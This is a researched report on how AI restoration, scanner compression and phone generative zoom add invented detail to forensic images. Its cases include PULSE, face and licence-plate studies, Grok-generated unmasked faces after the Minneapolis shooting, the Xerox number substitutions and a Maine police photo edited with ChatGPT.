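An output that passes can still contain a false detail, but Iagaru and colleagues proved that such a detail can change the noise-free recording by at most twice the noise limit. This is because the actual recording lies within that limit of what both the true scene and the restored scene would produce without noise. An invented van that fills half the frame will normally fail, but an invented pistol six pixels long may well pass. All this assumes that the examiner knows how the camera degraded the scene. With compressed phone video, a mismatch may only mean that the examiner modelled the phone badly.

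The same researchers also automated the search for rival scenes. Their program degrades every image in a library, keeps those that match the recording to within the noise, and returns the two that differ most. It found usable pairs among about 100,000 small patches of satellite images, but none among more than 16,500 brain images. A failed search doesn't prove that no rival exists, since a larger library might contain one. A successful search would be powerful in court, because jurors could see that a man with a phone and a man with a pistol both produce the same blurred recording.

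### Calibrated uncertainty

A disagreement map would be more useful if its numbers had a known meaning. A method is calibrated if its 90 per cent intervals contain the true value 90 per cent of the time, and likewise at every other level (*Bregman geometry-aware split Gibbs sampling for Bayesian Poisson inverse problems*, 2025). *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (Zach, Haouchat and Unser, 2025) tested popular diffusion methods on artificial signals of 64 values, for which the correct spread could be computed very precisely. None of the methods was calibrated. Photographs are far more complicated, so there is little reason to expect better results on them.

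Developers can train models for calibration. In *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (2026), this training widened the spread of restorations by 15 to 58 per cent but made each one less accurate, which fits the theorem that realism adds uncertainty.

The intervals can be correct at every pixel even when the overall shape is wrong. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are each bright in half the runs. They might always be bright together, which suggests an object that may or may not be there, or exactly one might be bright in each run, which suggests an edge that could face either way. The intervals are identical in both cases. *The information content of optical intensity interferometry* (2026) describes the same problem in astronomical images, where restorations can be calibrated at each pixel and still put the structure in the wrong place.

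Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, offer something closer to what a court might use, a mask that marks the trustworthy parts of a restored image. They first map disagreement over many runs, then trust only pixels below a threshold. To set it, they take n images with known originals and find the highest threshold for which

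(sum of worst errors + 3) / (n + 1) ≤ α

An image's worst error is the largest error inside its trusted area, on a scale from 0 to 3. The extra 3 allows for the next image having the largest possible error. If that image comes from the same source as the others, its worst error inside the trusted area will be no more than α on average. The method works with any generative program, including one whose workings are secret.

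In one demonstration, people marked visible differences between restored images and the originals, and α was 0.187. Errors were scored as 1 for a marked difference and 0 otherwise, so the guarantee allows up to 18.7 per cent of images to have a marked difference inside the trusted area. The masks also rejected large parts of the pictures. The experiments used photographs of landscapes, buildings and food, so the guarantee would not apply to a shooting filmed at night.

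*Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems* (2025) removes the need for originals by estimating the error from the noisy recordings. Its results nearly matched those from calibration with originals, but the tests covered noise and blur, which usually leave more detail in a recording than survives in a tiny, compressed figure. To validate the method for casework on footage like that in *Puloka*, an examiner would probably still need to film staged scenes with a better camera alongside the phone.

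## Restored faces and number plates

Faces and number plates are among the things forensic image examiners most often have to enhance, according to Jerian's *Can AI Be Used for Forensics and Investigations?* Both also suit experiments with ground truth, because researchers can compare a restored face with another photograph of the same person, and a restored plate with the same plate filmed from nearby. Plates are the easier problem, because each position holds one of only 36 letters and digits, while faces vary continuously.

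### A search through imaginary faces

*PULSE* (2020) introduced a program from Duke University that turns a face of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1,024 by 1,024. It uses StyleGAN, a generator that takes a list of numbers, z, and produces a realistic portrait, G(z), of somebody who doesn't exist. PULSE starts with a random list, shrinks the resulting portrait to 16 by 16 pixels and compares it with the blurred input, y. It then adjusts the list to reduce the difference, and repeats this many times. In symbols, it looks for

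min over z of ‖S(G(z)) − y‖², with ‖z‖ = √d

where S is the shrinking and d is how many numbers the list holds. The condition on z keeps the search among lists that the generator turns into believable faces.

When the search succeeds, the portrait shrinks to almost exactly the input, so it passes the check of degrading the output again and comparing the two. But each input pixel fixes only the average colour of a block of 64 by 64 output pixels, which is one number per colour channel for every 4,096 pixels. A great many faces share the same 256 averages, and a different starting list can lead to a different person. The developers warned that PULSE makes imaginary faces and can't identify anyone.

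In June 2020 someone gave the program a pixelated but still recognizable picture of Barack Obama, and it returned a white man. The white man's face could match the pixelated picture because a pixel's brightness depends on both the skin and the light. Skin that reflects 30 per cent of a light of strength 400 gives a pixel of 120, as does skin that reflects 60 per cent of a light of strength 200. StyleGAN was trained on photographs of mostly white faces, which probably made the search more likely to end at a pale face in dim light. People recognized Obama in the thumbnail because they already knew his face, but the program had no such information. This example proves that a restoration can fit its input and still change a person's apparent race, though one picture can't establish an error rate.

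*Identity and Attribute Preserving Thumbnail Upscaling* (2021) tried a different method on Obama's thumbnail. Across five attributes, including sex, smiling and narrow eyes, a better facial-feature extractor raised the share that were correct from 70.9 to 79.6 per cent, so about one in five was still wrong. The user could improve the score further by telling the program which attribute to produce. That would be risky in an investigation, because if a witness says the robber had narrow eyes and an officer enters that as a setting, the restored face will seem to confirm the witness's account.

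### Lineups of sharpened faces

Recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. A restored face can therefore look better to people but match worse. *Surveillance Facial Image Quality Assessment* (2026) warns that restoring surveillance faces can undermine reliable identification.

Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, tested how restoration affects facial recognition, using 491,414 photographs of 10,575 people, mostly celebrities. For each source photograph, they built a lineup of one other photograph of the same person and five of close lookalikes. The software had to pick the right person, and guessing would succeed 17 per cent of the time. They then restored the lineup photographs, left the source photograph alone, and repeated the test with two widely used recognition programs.

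| Treatment of the lineup photographs | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 73.0% |
| Turned to face the camera (CFR-GAN) | 80.4% | 58.7% |
| Turned, then sharpened (CFR-GAN and CodeFormer) | 77.8% | 68.7% |
| Rebuilt in 3D (NextFace) | 43.4% | 25.0% |

Every treatment made both programs worse, even though turning and sharpening corrected many errors. Before treatment, FaceNet was right in 73 per cent of lineups and wrong in 27 per cent. Turning and sharpening corrected 42.1 per cent of the wrong results, a gain of 11.4 percentage points, but made 21.5 per cent of the right results wrong, a loss of 15.7 points.

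Restoring only the failures would avoid the loss, but an investigator doesn't know which searches have failed. Norman and Farid trained a classifier to predict this, and report 92.8 per cent for ArcFace with selective restoration. That figure is doubtful because it matches what someone would get by knowing every failure in advance. ArcFace failed on 10.5 per cent of lineups, and restoration fixed 31.9 per cent of those failures, a gain of about 3.3 points. In the test that used the actual classifier, restoration fixed 221 of 3,178 correctly predicted failures and broke 31 of 292 lineups that the classifier had wrongly flagged. The net gain was 190 of 48,965 lineups, or about 0.4 percentage points.

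Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*, got a much more favourable result in a project with Dubai Police. They used two photographs of each of 3,000 people, damaged one, and had ArcFace compare it with the other. Then they repaired the damaged photograph with Flux.1 Kontext, a generative image editor, using written instructions to preserve the person's identity. Recognition rose from 29.1 to 84.5 per cent overall. It rose from 4.8 to 90.5 per cent for heavily blurred faces, from 4.8 to 52.4 per cent for faces compressed several times, and from 0 to 71.4 per cent for photographs shrunk to between a third and a sixth of their size and then enlarged.

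These numbers have problems too. The overall average for enhanced images appears to include undamaged originals, which scored 100 per cent, although leaving them out lowers it only to 82.3 per cent. More seriously, the percentage for every type of damage is a multiple of one twenty-first, rounded to the nearest tenth. This would be a remarkable coincidence if 3,000 people had been tested, and it suggests that those results came from 21 faces. The 90.5 per cent would then mean 19 out of 21. The paper also doesn't say how many strangers' photographs ArcFace compared with each face, which matters because a police database can hold millions.

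The two experiments may still be compatible. Norman and Farid mostly started with photographs that the software could already match, so there were more correct matches for restoration to spoil. Ugail and colleagues started with images that it could hardly match. A known amount of blur can leave much of a face's information in the picture, but in a form that a program trained on sharp photographs can't use. Real surveillance footage usually has several faults at once, which neither team tested. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* includes a CCTV face that no longer matched the right person after enhancement.

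Neither team reports results by race, sex or age. Norman and Farid call this a critical concern that needs its own study. An average could hide a large difference between groups. If enhancement raised accuracy by 5 points for 80 per cent of the people in a test and lowered it by 15 points for the other 20 per cent, the average would still rise by 1 point.

Averaging several pixelated images of the same person is a simpler method that may help human viewers. In *Enhancing CCTV*, Ritchie, Kramer and colleagues (2016) found that people matched faces less accurately when the images were pixelated, and that averaging restored their accuracy. Averages also helped two recognition programs. The method needs no generator, and the extra detail comes from other pictures of the actual person. But someone has to know that all the pictures show the same person. That is a reasonable assumption for consecutive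 video frames but a dangerous one for images from different cameras.

### The masked agent in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026 an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, aged 37, in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in the bystanders' videos. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to remove the mask, and within hours pictures of an unmasked man were circulating with the name Steve Grove. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reported that angry posts then targeted at least two men with that name who had no connection to the shooting. One owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and the other was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The Star Tribune, NPR and other outlets identified the agent as Jonathan Ross.

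The fact-checker PolitiFact found several versions of the unmasked man, including one smiling and one with both hands on his phone. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that the shop owner said he had never been to Minnesota. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. Tuquero thought the shop owner resembled the man in the pictures. Nobody had established where the name came from, so it may not have come from the picture, but a lifelike portrait could make the rumour seem confirmed.

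A covered face is a different problem from a blurred one, because the recording contains almost no information about the covered parts. In the equation y = Ax + e, where x is the scene and y the recording, blur makes A mix the brightness of the lips with that of the skin around them, so the recording still depends slightly on the lips. A mask makes A multiply the mouth, the chin and most of the nose by zero. Apart from a rough outline under the cloth, any change to them leaves the recording unchanged. More frames don't help, because they only add measurements of the cloth, whereas each shifted frame in the Czech pub case added a new measurement of the blade.

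A model can use the eyes and brow to guess the age or skin colour of the rest of the face. If the eyes and brow would fit one American adult in 1,000, that leaves roughly 260,000 people. A mouth drawn by Grok can't rule out any of them, and can only direct attention to those with a similar mouth.

Farid told NPR that AI enhancement tends to hallucinate facial details and can produce a clear picture that is "devoid of reality" when it comes to identifying someone. In *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, Cooper and Farid (2026) followed up with a large-scale test of whether commercial tools could produce unmasked faces that reliably match the true person, and concluded that these faces should not be used to identify people.

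### Seven characters in a row

If software reads each character of a seven-character plate correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it reads the whole plate correctly is

0.95⁷ = 0.698

or about 70 per cent. A reader that sounds nearly perfect would therefore send police after the wrong plate three times in ten.

Lorch, Agarwal and Farid (2019), in *Forensic Reconstruction of Severely Degraded License Plates*, measured how accuracy falls as plates get smaller in the image. They photographed real American plates, shrank the photographs and added noise, then tested a neural network on 1,000 of the resulting images. The table gives the results when the signal is about twice as strong as the noise. Its last column is the second column raised to the seventh power, which assumes that errors are independent.

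| Plate width in pixels | First guess right, per character | Right answer in top five, per character | Whole plate right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 95.5% | 99.6% | 72% |
| 35 | 90.9% | 98.9% | 51% |
| 25 | 72.9% | 93.3% | 11% |
| 20 | 52.5% | 83.3% | 1% |
| 15 | 27.9% | 62.2% | 0.01% |

When a plate is 25 pixels wide, each character is only three or four pixels wide. People in a similar earlier test read 33.3 per cent of characters at that width and noise level, less than half the network's score. This makes the software useful, but it also means that a juror can't check its answer by looking at the original. The network's score also depended heavily on its training. On the same real plates, it scored 39.8 per cent after training on simple artificial plates, 55.1 after training on more realistic ones, and 72.9 after further training on real photographs.

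Errors on real plates aren't quite independent, because a plate smeared by motion tends to have several characters that are hard to read. For *LPLC*, Wojcik, Lima and colleagues (2025) collected 12,687 plates from traffic cameras across the Brazilian state of Paraná and sorted them by legibility. On the plates they rated "poor", the better of two reading programs got 93.78 per cent of characters right. If its errors were independent, it would have read 64 per cent of whole plates correctly, but it read 72.34 per cent. The plates it misread had about 1.6 wrong characters on average.

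### Does sharpening a plate help?

For *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios*, Nascimento, Lima and colleagues (2025) filmed each vehicle both far from the camera and close to it, so they didn't have to degrade images artificially. They tested super-resolution on the distant frames and used the close ones to establish the correct plate number. Plate-reading software got every character right on 2.2 per cent of plates from a single distant frame, and on 29.9 per cent after the best super-resolution. Sharpening five frames separately and taking a vote on each character raised this to 42.3 per cent. Even then, the software misread more than half the plates, although it got at least five of the seven characters right on 86.9 per cent of all plates.

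Resolution made a large difference. With the five-frame method, the software read 23.5 per cent of plates from video of 1,280 by 960 pixels, where a distant plate was typically 35 pixels wide. It read 61.4 per cent from video of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, where plates were typically 49 pixels wide. In some failures, the models produced clear but incorrect letters, redrawing a W as a K, a B as an R or an H, and an M as an H.

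Wojcik and colleagues ran three super-resolution models on 11,027 legible number plates and found that a plate-reading program more often read the results worse than better. Real-ESRGAN, the least harmful model, improved the reading of 647 plates and worsened it for 1,945. Even among plates rated "poor", which had the most to gain, it improved 160 and worsened 1,069. Another model worsened 9,741 of the 11,027 plates and introduced characters that were not in the originals.

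The studies probably disagree mainly because their models were trained differently. Nascimento and colleagues trained their models on plates from the same camera they tested, while Wojcik and colleagues applied models trained elsewhere to pictures from hundreds of unfamiliar cameras. Police work resembles the Wojcik study, since a petrol station's camera is rarely one that the developers trained on. Tests with artificial damage can also greatly overstate a model's accuracy. One model scored 93.9 per cent on artificially degraded plates but 19.6 per cent on the real distant ones.

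Part of the gain may also come from a mismatch between distant plates and software built to read sharp ones. *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams read each plate from five real low-resolution frames. The winner trained a super-resolution model together with its plate-reading model and got 82.13 per cent of 3,000 plates entirely right. The third-placed team read the frames without super-resolution and got 80.17 per cent. Software can therefore sometimes read plates well without sharpening the picture, and reading them directly doesn't produce a misleadingly clear image to show a jury.

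Super-resolution may help more on the smallest plates. *HAT Super-Resolution and a PARSeq+CLIP4STR Voting Ensemble* (Sivarama Krishnan and Sivarama Krishnan, 2026) describes an entry in a contest to read French plates as narrow as 12 pixels, each shown in ten frames. Two reading programs together scored 7.27 out of 10 without super-resolution, while one of them alone scored 9.27 with it.

### Confidence and the right to leave a blank

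That contest gave 2 points for a correct character, took away 1 for a wrong one and gave 0 for a blank. A guess with probability p of being right scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, so guessing beats leaving a blank only if p is above one third. When the entry left its doubtful characters blank, its score rose from 9.62 to 9.73. A court would presumably want a much harsher rule. If a wrong character lost 19 times as many points as a right one gained, the software should leave a blank unless its guess was at least 95 per cent likely to be right.

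Such a rule works only if the software gives lower confidence scores to wrong readings. Laroca and colleagues report that the winner's average confidence was 6.67 points higher on plates it read correctly than on those it misread. It might have averaged 97 per cent when right and 90 when wrong, and an investigator would trust both. Among the top 20 teams the gap ranged from 2.38 to 22.80 points, with little relation to accuracy. The gap is a crude measure, because even a small one could separate right from wrong readings perfectly if their scores never overlapped. Still, an investigator who sees "90 per cent" can't assume that nine in ten such readings are correct.

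In *Benchmarking Probabilistic Deep Learning Methods for License Plate Recognition*, Schirrmacher, Lorch and colleagues (2023) tested confidence more directly on artificial Czech plates. One of their methods runs a network five times with random parts switched off and treats disagreement between the runs as a warning. They scored how well such warnings picked out wrong characters, with 1 for perfect and about 0.5 for guessing. With mild speckle noise, the better methods scored 0.92 to 0.96. On strongly degraded plates, which people can't read for themselves, the best score for each kind of damage was between 0.59 and 0.72.

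### Sixty plates or one picture

A company representative explains in Forensic Focus' *AI-Powered License Plate Reading With Amped DeepPlate* that DeepPlate, from Jerian's company Amped, gives investigators a list of possible plate readings instead of an enhanced image. It ranks the possible characters for each position by confidence. According to Police Oracle, it then multiplies those confidences to rank 60 possible plates.

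Suppose the software assigns near-total probability to five characters on a plate, but gives 8 a 60 per cent chance and B 40 per cent in one position, and 0 a 70 per cent chance and D 30 per cent in another. The four possible plates have probabilities of 42, 28, 18 and 12 per cent, so even the most likely one is probably wrong. A generative program would draw one of the four, perhaps in sharp detail, and nobody looking at the image would know about the other three. If the software lists all four instead, police can look them up and may find that only one belongs to a silver hatchback like the one in the video.

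Figures from Lorch and colleagues suggest how much a list of candidate plates can add. For plates 25 pixels wide, the first guess gets the whole plate right only about 11 per cent of the time. Keeping the top five characters in every position would include the right plate about 62 per cent of the time, again assuming independent errors. But that makes 5⁷, or 78,125, candidates, so a list of 60 will miss many of them. Multiplying the characters' confidences also treats the characters as independent, and if the confidences are too high, the products will be too.

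Jerian accepts this kind of analysis more readily than AI enhancement because reading a plate leaves the image unchanged. The distinction is sound as long as nobody reduces the list of possible matches to a single name.

Forensic Focus' *AI-Powered License Plate Detection With DeepPlate* describes some protection against that. Before showing any results, the program warns users not to rely on them as evidence and encourages them to read the plate themselves first. Reading it first helps because an officer who has already seen an 8 at the top of the list may well see an 8 in the blur. At most one of the 60 plates is correct, so any others that are in use belong to people whose cars weren't in the video.

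## Scanners and phone cameras that substitute detail while recording

In the cases so far, someone processed an existing recording, so an examiner could usually go back to the original file. Some scanners and phones substitute detail while recording, so the first file anyone can examine may already contain the substituted detail.

### Room sizes on a building plan

In July 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel was looking at a scanned building plan on which one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and the much larger room next to it as 14. The wrong numbers were sharp and sat neatly in their boxes. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, Kriesel describes scanning the plan on two Xerox machines. One made the same mistakes every time, while the other produced different wrong numbers on each of three runs. In an older scan of a cost table, a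 65 had become an 85, which someone noticed only because the figures in such tables usually go up in order.

The wrong numbers came from the way the machines compressed the page, not from text recognition, which was switched off. The machines saved scans in JBIG2, a format for storing pages of text in small files. Software that writes this format can cut the page into small pieces, group the pieces that look alike, save one piece from each group and reuse it in place of the others. This saves a lot of space on a page with hundreds of copies of the letter e.

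At 200 dots per inch, a digit in 7-point Arial covers roughly 14 by 9 pixels. Suppose closing the upper loop of a 6 to make an 8 changes six of those 126 pixels, and the software treats two shapes as the same if they differ in fewer than eight. It will then group some 6s with 8s, and if it saves an 8 to represent the group, the 6s will become 8s. A stricter limit would keep the two digits apart, but specks and uneven toner can also make two printed 6s differ by six pixels, so the software would have to save many more shapes and the file would grow.

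Kriesel printed a test page in 7-point Arial and got many false 8s, often surrounded by correct 6s. A safer version of the method also saves the differences between each original piece and its replacement, which lets the software restore the 6. Kriesel could not see Xerox's code, but he concluded that the machines had skipped this step.

Each false 8 was a real scan of an 8 from elsewhere on the page, not the output of a generative model, but for the reader the result was the same as invented detail. Heavy JPEG compression would have turned a small 6 into a smudge, which the reader would at least have known to check.

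### A warning that readers of the scan never saw

Kriesel told Xerox about the problem on 25 July, but the support staff he dealt with had never heard of it. He published his findings about a week later. Xerox then pointed to a warning beside the quality settings in the machine's web interface that "character substitution errors may occur with some originals", a risk that came with the "normal" setting.

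On 7 August Rick Dastin, a Xerox vice-president, assured customers that they would not see substituted characters at the factory settings. Kriesel then reproduced the fault at the factory compression setting and 300 dots per inch. By 11 August Xerox had found a software bug that could substitute characters even in the default and highest-quality modes, as Dastin acknowledged in *Update on Scanning Issue*. Xerox released the first patches on 22 August.

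Dastin (2013) announced the patches in *Scanning Software Patches Ready* and still blamed the errors on "stress documents" with very small type or stray pixels. Kriesel replied that the machines also changed characters that were perfectly readable on paper. His test page supports this, although its type was small. According to Xerox (2013), the fault affected only scans to digital files, not ordinary copying, printing or faxing.

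According to Kriesel, the bug was eight years old and affected hundreds of thousands of machines. Xerox sold through many separate dealers and had no central list of customers, so it was unclear how many machines got the patch. The on-screen warning could at best have helped the administrator who chose the setting. An engineer who received the PDF by email had no reason to suspect that a load figure was wrong.

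An examiner can find some traces of the substitution. Xerox staff, replying to a customer below Dastin's updates, noted that substituted characters match to the pixel. Two digits printed and scanned separately almost never do, so exact matches show where the machine reused a piece, though not what was on the paper. Kriesel went too far when he concluded from this, in what he called an amateurish legal evaluation, that such scans have no legal value at all, even if nobody finds an error. If a scanned invoice lists 85, 40 and 30 with a total of 135, the arithmetic shows that something is wrong and suggests that the 85 was a 65. But a room size or a medicine dose often has no total to check it against.

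### When the scan replaces the paper

The surest remedy is to look at the original page, if it still exists. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes a guideline on "replacement scanning", in which an organization scans its paper records and then destroys them. Duff Johnson (2015), in *German TR RESISCAN bans lossy JBIG2 for legally-significant content*, reports that from 16 March 2015 the guideline prohibited both the kind of pattern matching that Xerox had used and the safer version that stores the differences.

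BSI (2017) then barred all "symbol coding", a term it explains in a footnote by reference to the JBIG2 standard. In another footnote, it warns that even a correct implementation can't provide the necessary legal certainty, because nobody can reliably establish that the scan matches the original. Other compression methods that lose information remain acceptable in principle.

Banning even the safer version is defensible, although the stored differences can restore every character exactly. An office that buys a scanner can't easily check whether it stores them, and Xerox had been wrong about its own default setting. A ban is also easier to apply than an inspection. For ordinary documents in large batches, the guideline allows spot checks, which are meant to catch problems such as missing pages and poor legibility and would miss a crisp 8 in place of a 6.

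The BSI guideline is only a recommendation unless a law gives it more force, as one does for federal agencies. According to the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archives, these agencies may replace paper with scans if the process follows the state of the art and the scan matches the page in appearance and content. The Bundesarchiv says the guideline can count as the state of the art.

### Craters that were not on the screen

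In March 2023 a Reddit user shrank a picture of the Moon to 170 by 170 pixels, blurred it and displayed it on a monitor. He then photographed the monitor from across a dark room with a Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra. The phone's picture showed crater detail that was not on the monitor, so the phone could not have recovered it by combining several frames, as phones often do to get extra detail. Samsung said the camera recognizes the Moon and enhances it with a deep-learning model, which users can switch off.

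The Moon suits learned detail especially well because it always shows nearly the same face to Earth, so craters learned from other photographs will mostly be in the right places. But the model might draw sharp craters through haze, which could mislead a court that wanted to know how hazy the sky was on the night of a collision. Other subjects vary much more. In Amped Software's *Fifty Shades of Fake*, Jerian mentions that Samsung phones have also added teeth to babies.

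### One sensor pixel for a hundred saved ones

Google's Pixel 10 Pro, released in 2025, brought generative enhancement to nearly any distant subject. Its 48-megapixel telephoto camera magnifies five times. For higher magnifications, the phone uses only the middle of the sensor and enlarges the result. At 100x, it uses one twentieth of the sensor's width and height, or one four-hundredth of its pixels. The table assumes that the phone uses a single frame and saves a 12-megapixel picture. Its last row is for the Pixel 11 Pro, which also has a 48-megapixel telephoto camera.

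| Zoom | Sensor pixels used | Saved pixels per sensor pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 48,000,000 | 0.25 |
| 30x | 1,333,333 | 9 |
| 100x | 120,000 | 100 |
| 120x | 83,333 | 144 |

Combining frames helps, as it did with the machete video in the Czech pub case. But at 100x zoom, even 16 perfectly shifted frames would supply only 16 measurements for every 100 saved pixels.

Google's *Inside Pixel 10 Pro's 100x AI-Powered Pro Zoom Camera* explains that the phone captures several frames, analyses the scene and uses generative AI to rebuild the image with "new, detail-rich pixels". Google's launch announcement, *Powerful and proactive*, says the phone will "recover and refine intricate details", but "recover" is accurate only for detail that came from the extra frames, because the AI generated the rest. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* calls the software the first diffusion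 model to run in the Pixel camera and recommends it for wildlife, landscapes and landmarks.

The Pixel camera's generative AI model runs only beyond 30x zoom and does not alter people. According to Allison Johnson's *The newest Pixels put generative AI right inside the camera* (2025), it works on the picture after the user has taken it, and the phone saves the unenhanced version next to the result. Isaac Reynolds, a product manager for the Pixel camera, told Johnson that generative AI is "just a different algorithm with different artifacts". Phones have indeed long used algorithms to fill in detail lost when zooming, but the new artefacts are harder to spot.

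Early results varied widely. Android Authority found that a stain on a hotel wall in Phoenix kept its shape and colour in one picture, but that a passenger jet in a 100x picture had very thin wings and an engine detached from one of them. PhoneArena reported a picture with text unrelated to the original. In Tom's Guide's *I captured these 100x Pro Res Zoom photos with the Pixel 10*, a reviewer photographed the Moon with both the phone and a telescope, and found many of the phone's craters convincing but not entirely accurate. These are single pictures, and nobody appears to have published an error rate.

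TechRepublic's *Google Simplifies Pixel 10 Pro's 100x Zoom Branding With New Name* (2026) reports that Google renamed the feature from Pro Res Zoom to Pro Zoom in March 2026 without changing what it does. That August, *The Pixel 11 series* (Boone and Rathi, 2026) announced the Pixel 11 Pro, which extends the feature to 120x, with a footnote that results may vary.

PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) found the enhanced pictures usable, especially for social media, but text too small to read came out as nonsense shapes. The software still did not alter people. According to the review, Samsung's S26 Ultra builds generative AI much more heavily into its camera app.

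Excluding people from AI enhancement removes the most dangerous use, since the model won't give a distant suspect a new face. The model can still alter a number plate, a shop sign or a bag on the ground. The exclusion also depends on the phone recognizing a person, which may be hard when the person is a few dark pixels behind a parked car.

### Unedited files that are wrong

Examiners distinguish between the integrity of a file and its authenticity. In the SWGDE definitions that Amped Software quotes, integrity means that the data is complete and unaltered since acquisition, while authentication means establishing that the data accurately represents what it purports to be. Integrity used to be good evidence of authenticity, because most ways of falsifying a photograph changed the file. If the camera itself adds the detail, an examiner can confirm that the file is unaltered since the phone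 saved it, even though the photo shows a jet's engine in the wrong place. A witness may truthfully swear that they took the photo and never edited it, and that testimony may well meet the low legal standard for authentication.

In *Puloka*, Fredericks could go back to the bystander's clip. But if a bystander photographs a departing car's number plate at 100x, keeps the sharp version and deletes the blurred one, the sharp version is the earliest file anyone has.

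A phone can also create a false picture from real parts. The Pixel 10's Auto Best Take examines up to 150 frames of a group taken over several seconds. Google says that if no single frame shows everyone at their best, the phone blends several into one. Each face may be accurate, but if one man looked at the camera at the start and another looked three seconds later, the picture falsely shows them looking at the same time. That could matter in a dispute about who was watching when somebody fell.

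Jerian thinks video probably deserves more trust than still photographs for now, because a phone processing 30 frames a second has little time for each. That limit doesn't apply to processing done after recording. Pixel 11 owners can upload video to Google's servers to improve its quality. PetaPixel's review says this can take many hours, but doesn't say that it invents detail.

He also warns about AI-based compression, which some makers of surveillance systems already advertise. Examples from research on such methods show altered digits and traffic signals. Surveillance footage compressed this way would have the same problem as the Xerox scans, but with no paper original to check it against.

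### Raw files and signed records

One answer is to keep a raw file, which is closer to what the sensor recorded because the phone stores it before most of the usual processing. Google's *Change your Camera app settings* shows that on most Pixels the user has to enable raw files in the advanced settings and then turn them on. A bystander photographing a fight is unlikely to have done that. Raw files from the Pixel 11 Pro include the colour style the user has chosen, though PetaPixel found that editing can largely reverse it. An examiner therefore still has to ask what the phone did to a raw file before saving it.

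Another answer is a signed record of how the phone made the picture. Pixel 10 phones attach one, called Content Credentials, to every JPEG from the built-in camera app. The phone signs the record with a secret key held in a security chip, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has since changed the picture without updating the record. Lynch and Hanna (2025) explain in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that the phone can also add a trusted time-stamp while offline, using a clock that the user can't reset.

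Google labels ordinary photographs as well as AI-edited ones because people tend to assume that anything without an AI label is genuine. According to IPTC, a standards body for news media, ordinary Pixel 10 photographs are labelled "computational capture", and those altered with the phone's AI tools are labelled "Edited using Generative AI". Google Photos displays the first label as "Media captured with a camera". Allison Johnson reports that pictures enhanced by the phone's zoom model are labelled "edited with AI tools", so a lawyer who checks the record will at least learn that the model ran.

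The label applies to the whole file and doesn't mark which pixels are new. According to a Google help page, the same words appear after someone removes an object with Magic Eraser, so they could mean that the owner erased a litter bin or that the phone redrew a number plate. Google also says that Content Credentials can't show whether a photograph is real or fake, and that the web version of Google Photos doesn't display them, so a lawyer who opens the picture there won't see the label.

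If someone photographs a doctored picture on a monitor, as the Reddit user photographed the blurred Moon, the phone can add a valid signature that accurately labels the result as captured with a camera, even though the scene is false. The records also reveal little about who took a picture. To protect privacy, Google uses each key for only one image, so investigators can't use the keys to trace two signed photographs to the same phone.

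## Police use of AI-altered images before trial

Police use many pictures that no judge reviews. Officers post them on Facebook, send them to television stations, or look at them once while deciding whom to investigate. Nobody applies the Frye or Daubert test at that stage, so if software has invented part of a picture, the police or the public have to notice it.

### A badge added in Westbrook, Maine

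On 24 June 2025, police in Westbrook, a suburb of Portland, seized about 61 grams of fentanyl and 23 grams of methamphetamine at a house on Brackett Street. The department usually lays a real badge beside seized items, according to PetaPixel's *Cops Use ChatGPT to Edit Drugs Bust Photo, Goes Horribly Wrong* (2025). This time, an officer photographed the drugs and asked ChatGPT to add a badge to the picture. Reed's *Police department apologizes for sharing AI-altered photo of seized drugs* reports that a colleague posted the result on the department's Facebook page at 7 p.m. on Sunday 29 June.

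ChatGPT produced a new version of the whole picture, whereas an ordinary photo editor would have pasted the badge on top and left the rest unchanged. Bangor Daily News (2025) reported that the words "Diablo" and "Suboxone" on the packaging became unreadable, some packages shrank and other items vanished. In remarks quoted in Miami Herald's *Police apologize after using AI-altered photo to boast about Maine drug bust*, Captain Steven Goldberg also mentioned a spoon and a case, and said the department had no good explanation for the changes.

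Facebook users saw the gibberish on the packages and accused the police of posting an AI image. The department replied shortly before 11 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July that "this is NOT an AI-generated photo". It said that the packaging was probably foreign, and that whoever made it might have used AI to design a knock-off. The department was wrong, but it had seen gibberish on illicit packaging before, which made the invented lettering easier to believe.

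The officer showed Goldberg the original photograph, and they noticed differences from the posted image, according to the Sun Journal. The department deleted both posts and published the original at 12:50 p.m., about two hours after the denial. In its apology, the department blamed a "photoshop app", and Goldberg then told reporters that the app was ChatGPT. *Westbrook Police Respond to Allegations of AI-Generated Photo* (Tomic, 2025) reports that the department also invited journalists to inspect the drugs. A newspaper photographer took a new picture that day.

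Nobody had offered the altered picture in court, and the police still had the drugs. But the department that had made the seizure falsely said in its denial, "What you see is what was seized by officers", which is very close to what a witness says when authenticating a photograph. Goldberg said the department would stop using AI for social media posts, and the police chief, Sean Lally, said it would stop posting pictures of evidence altogether.

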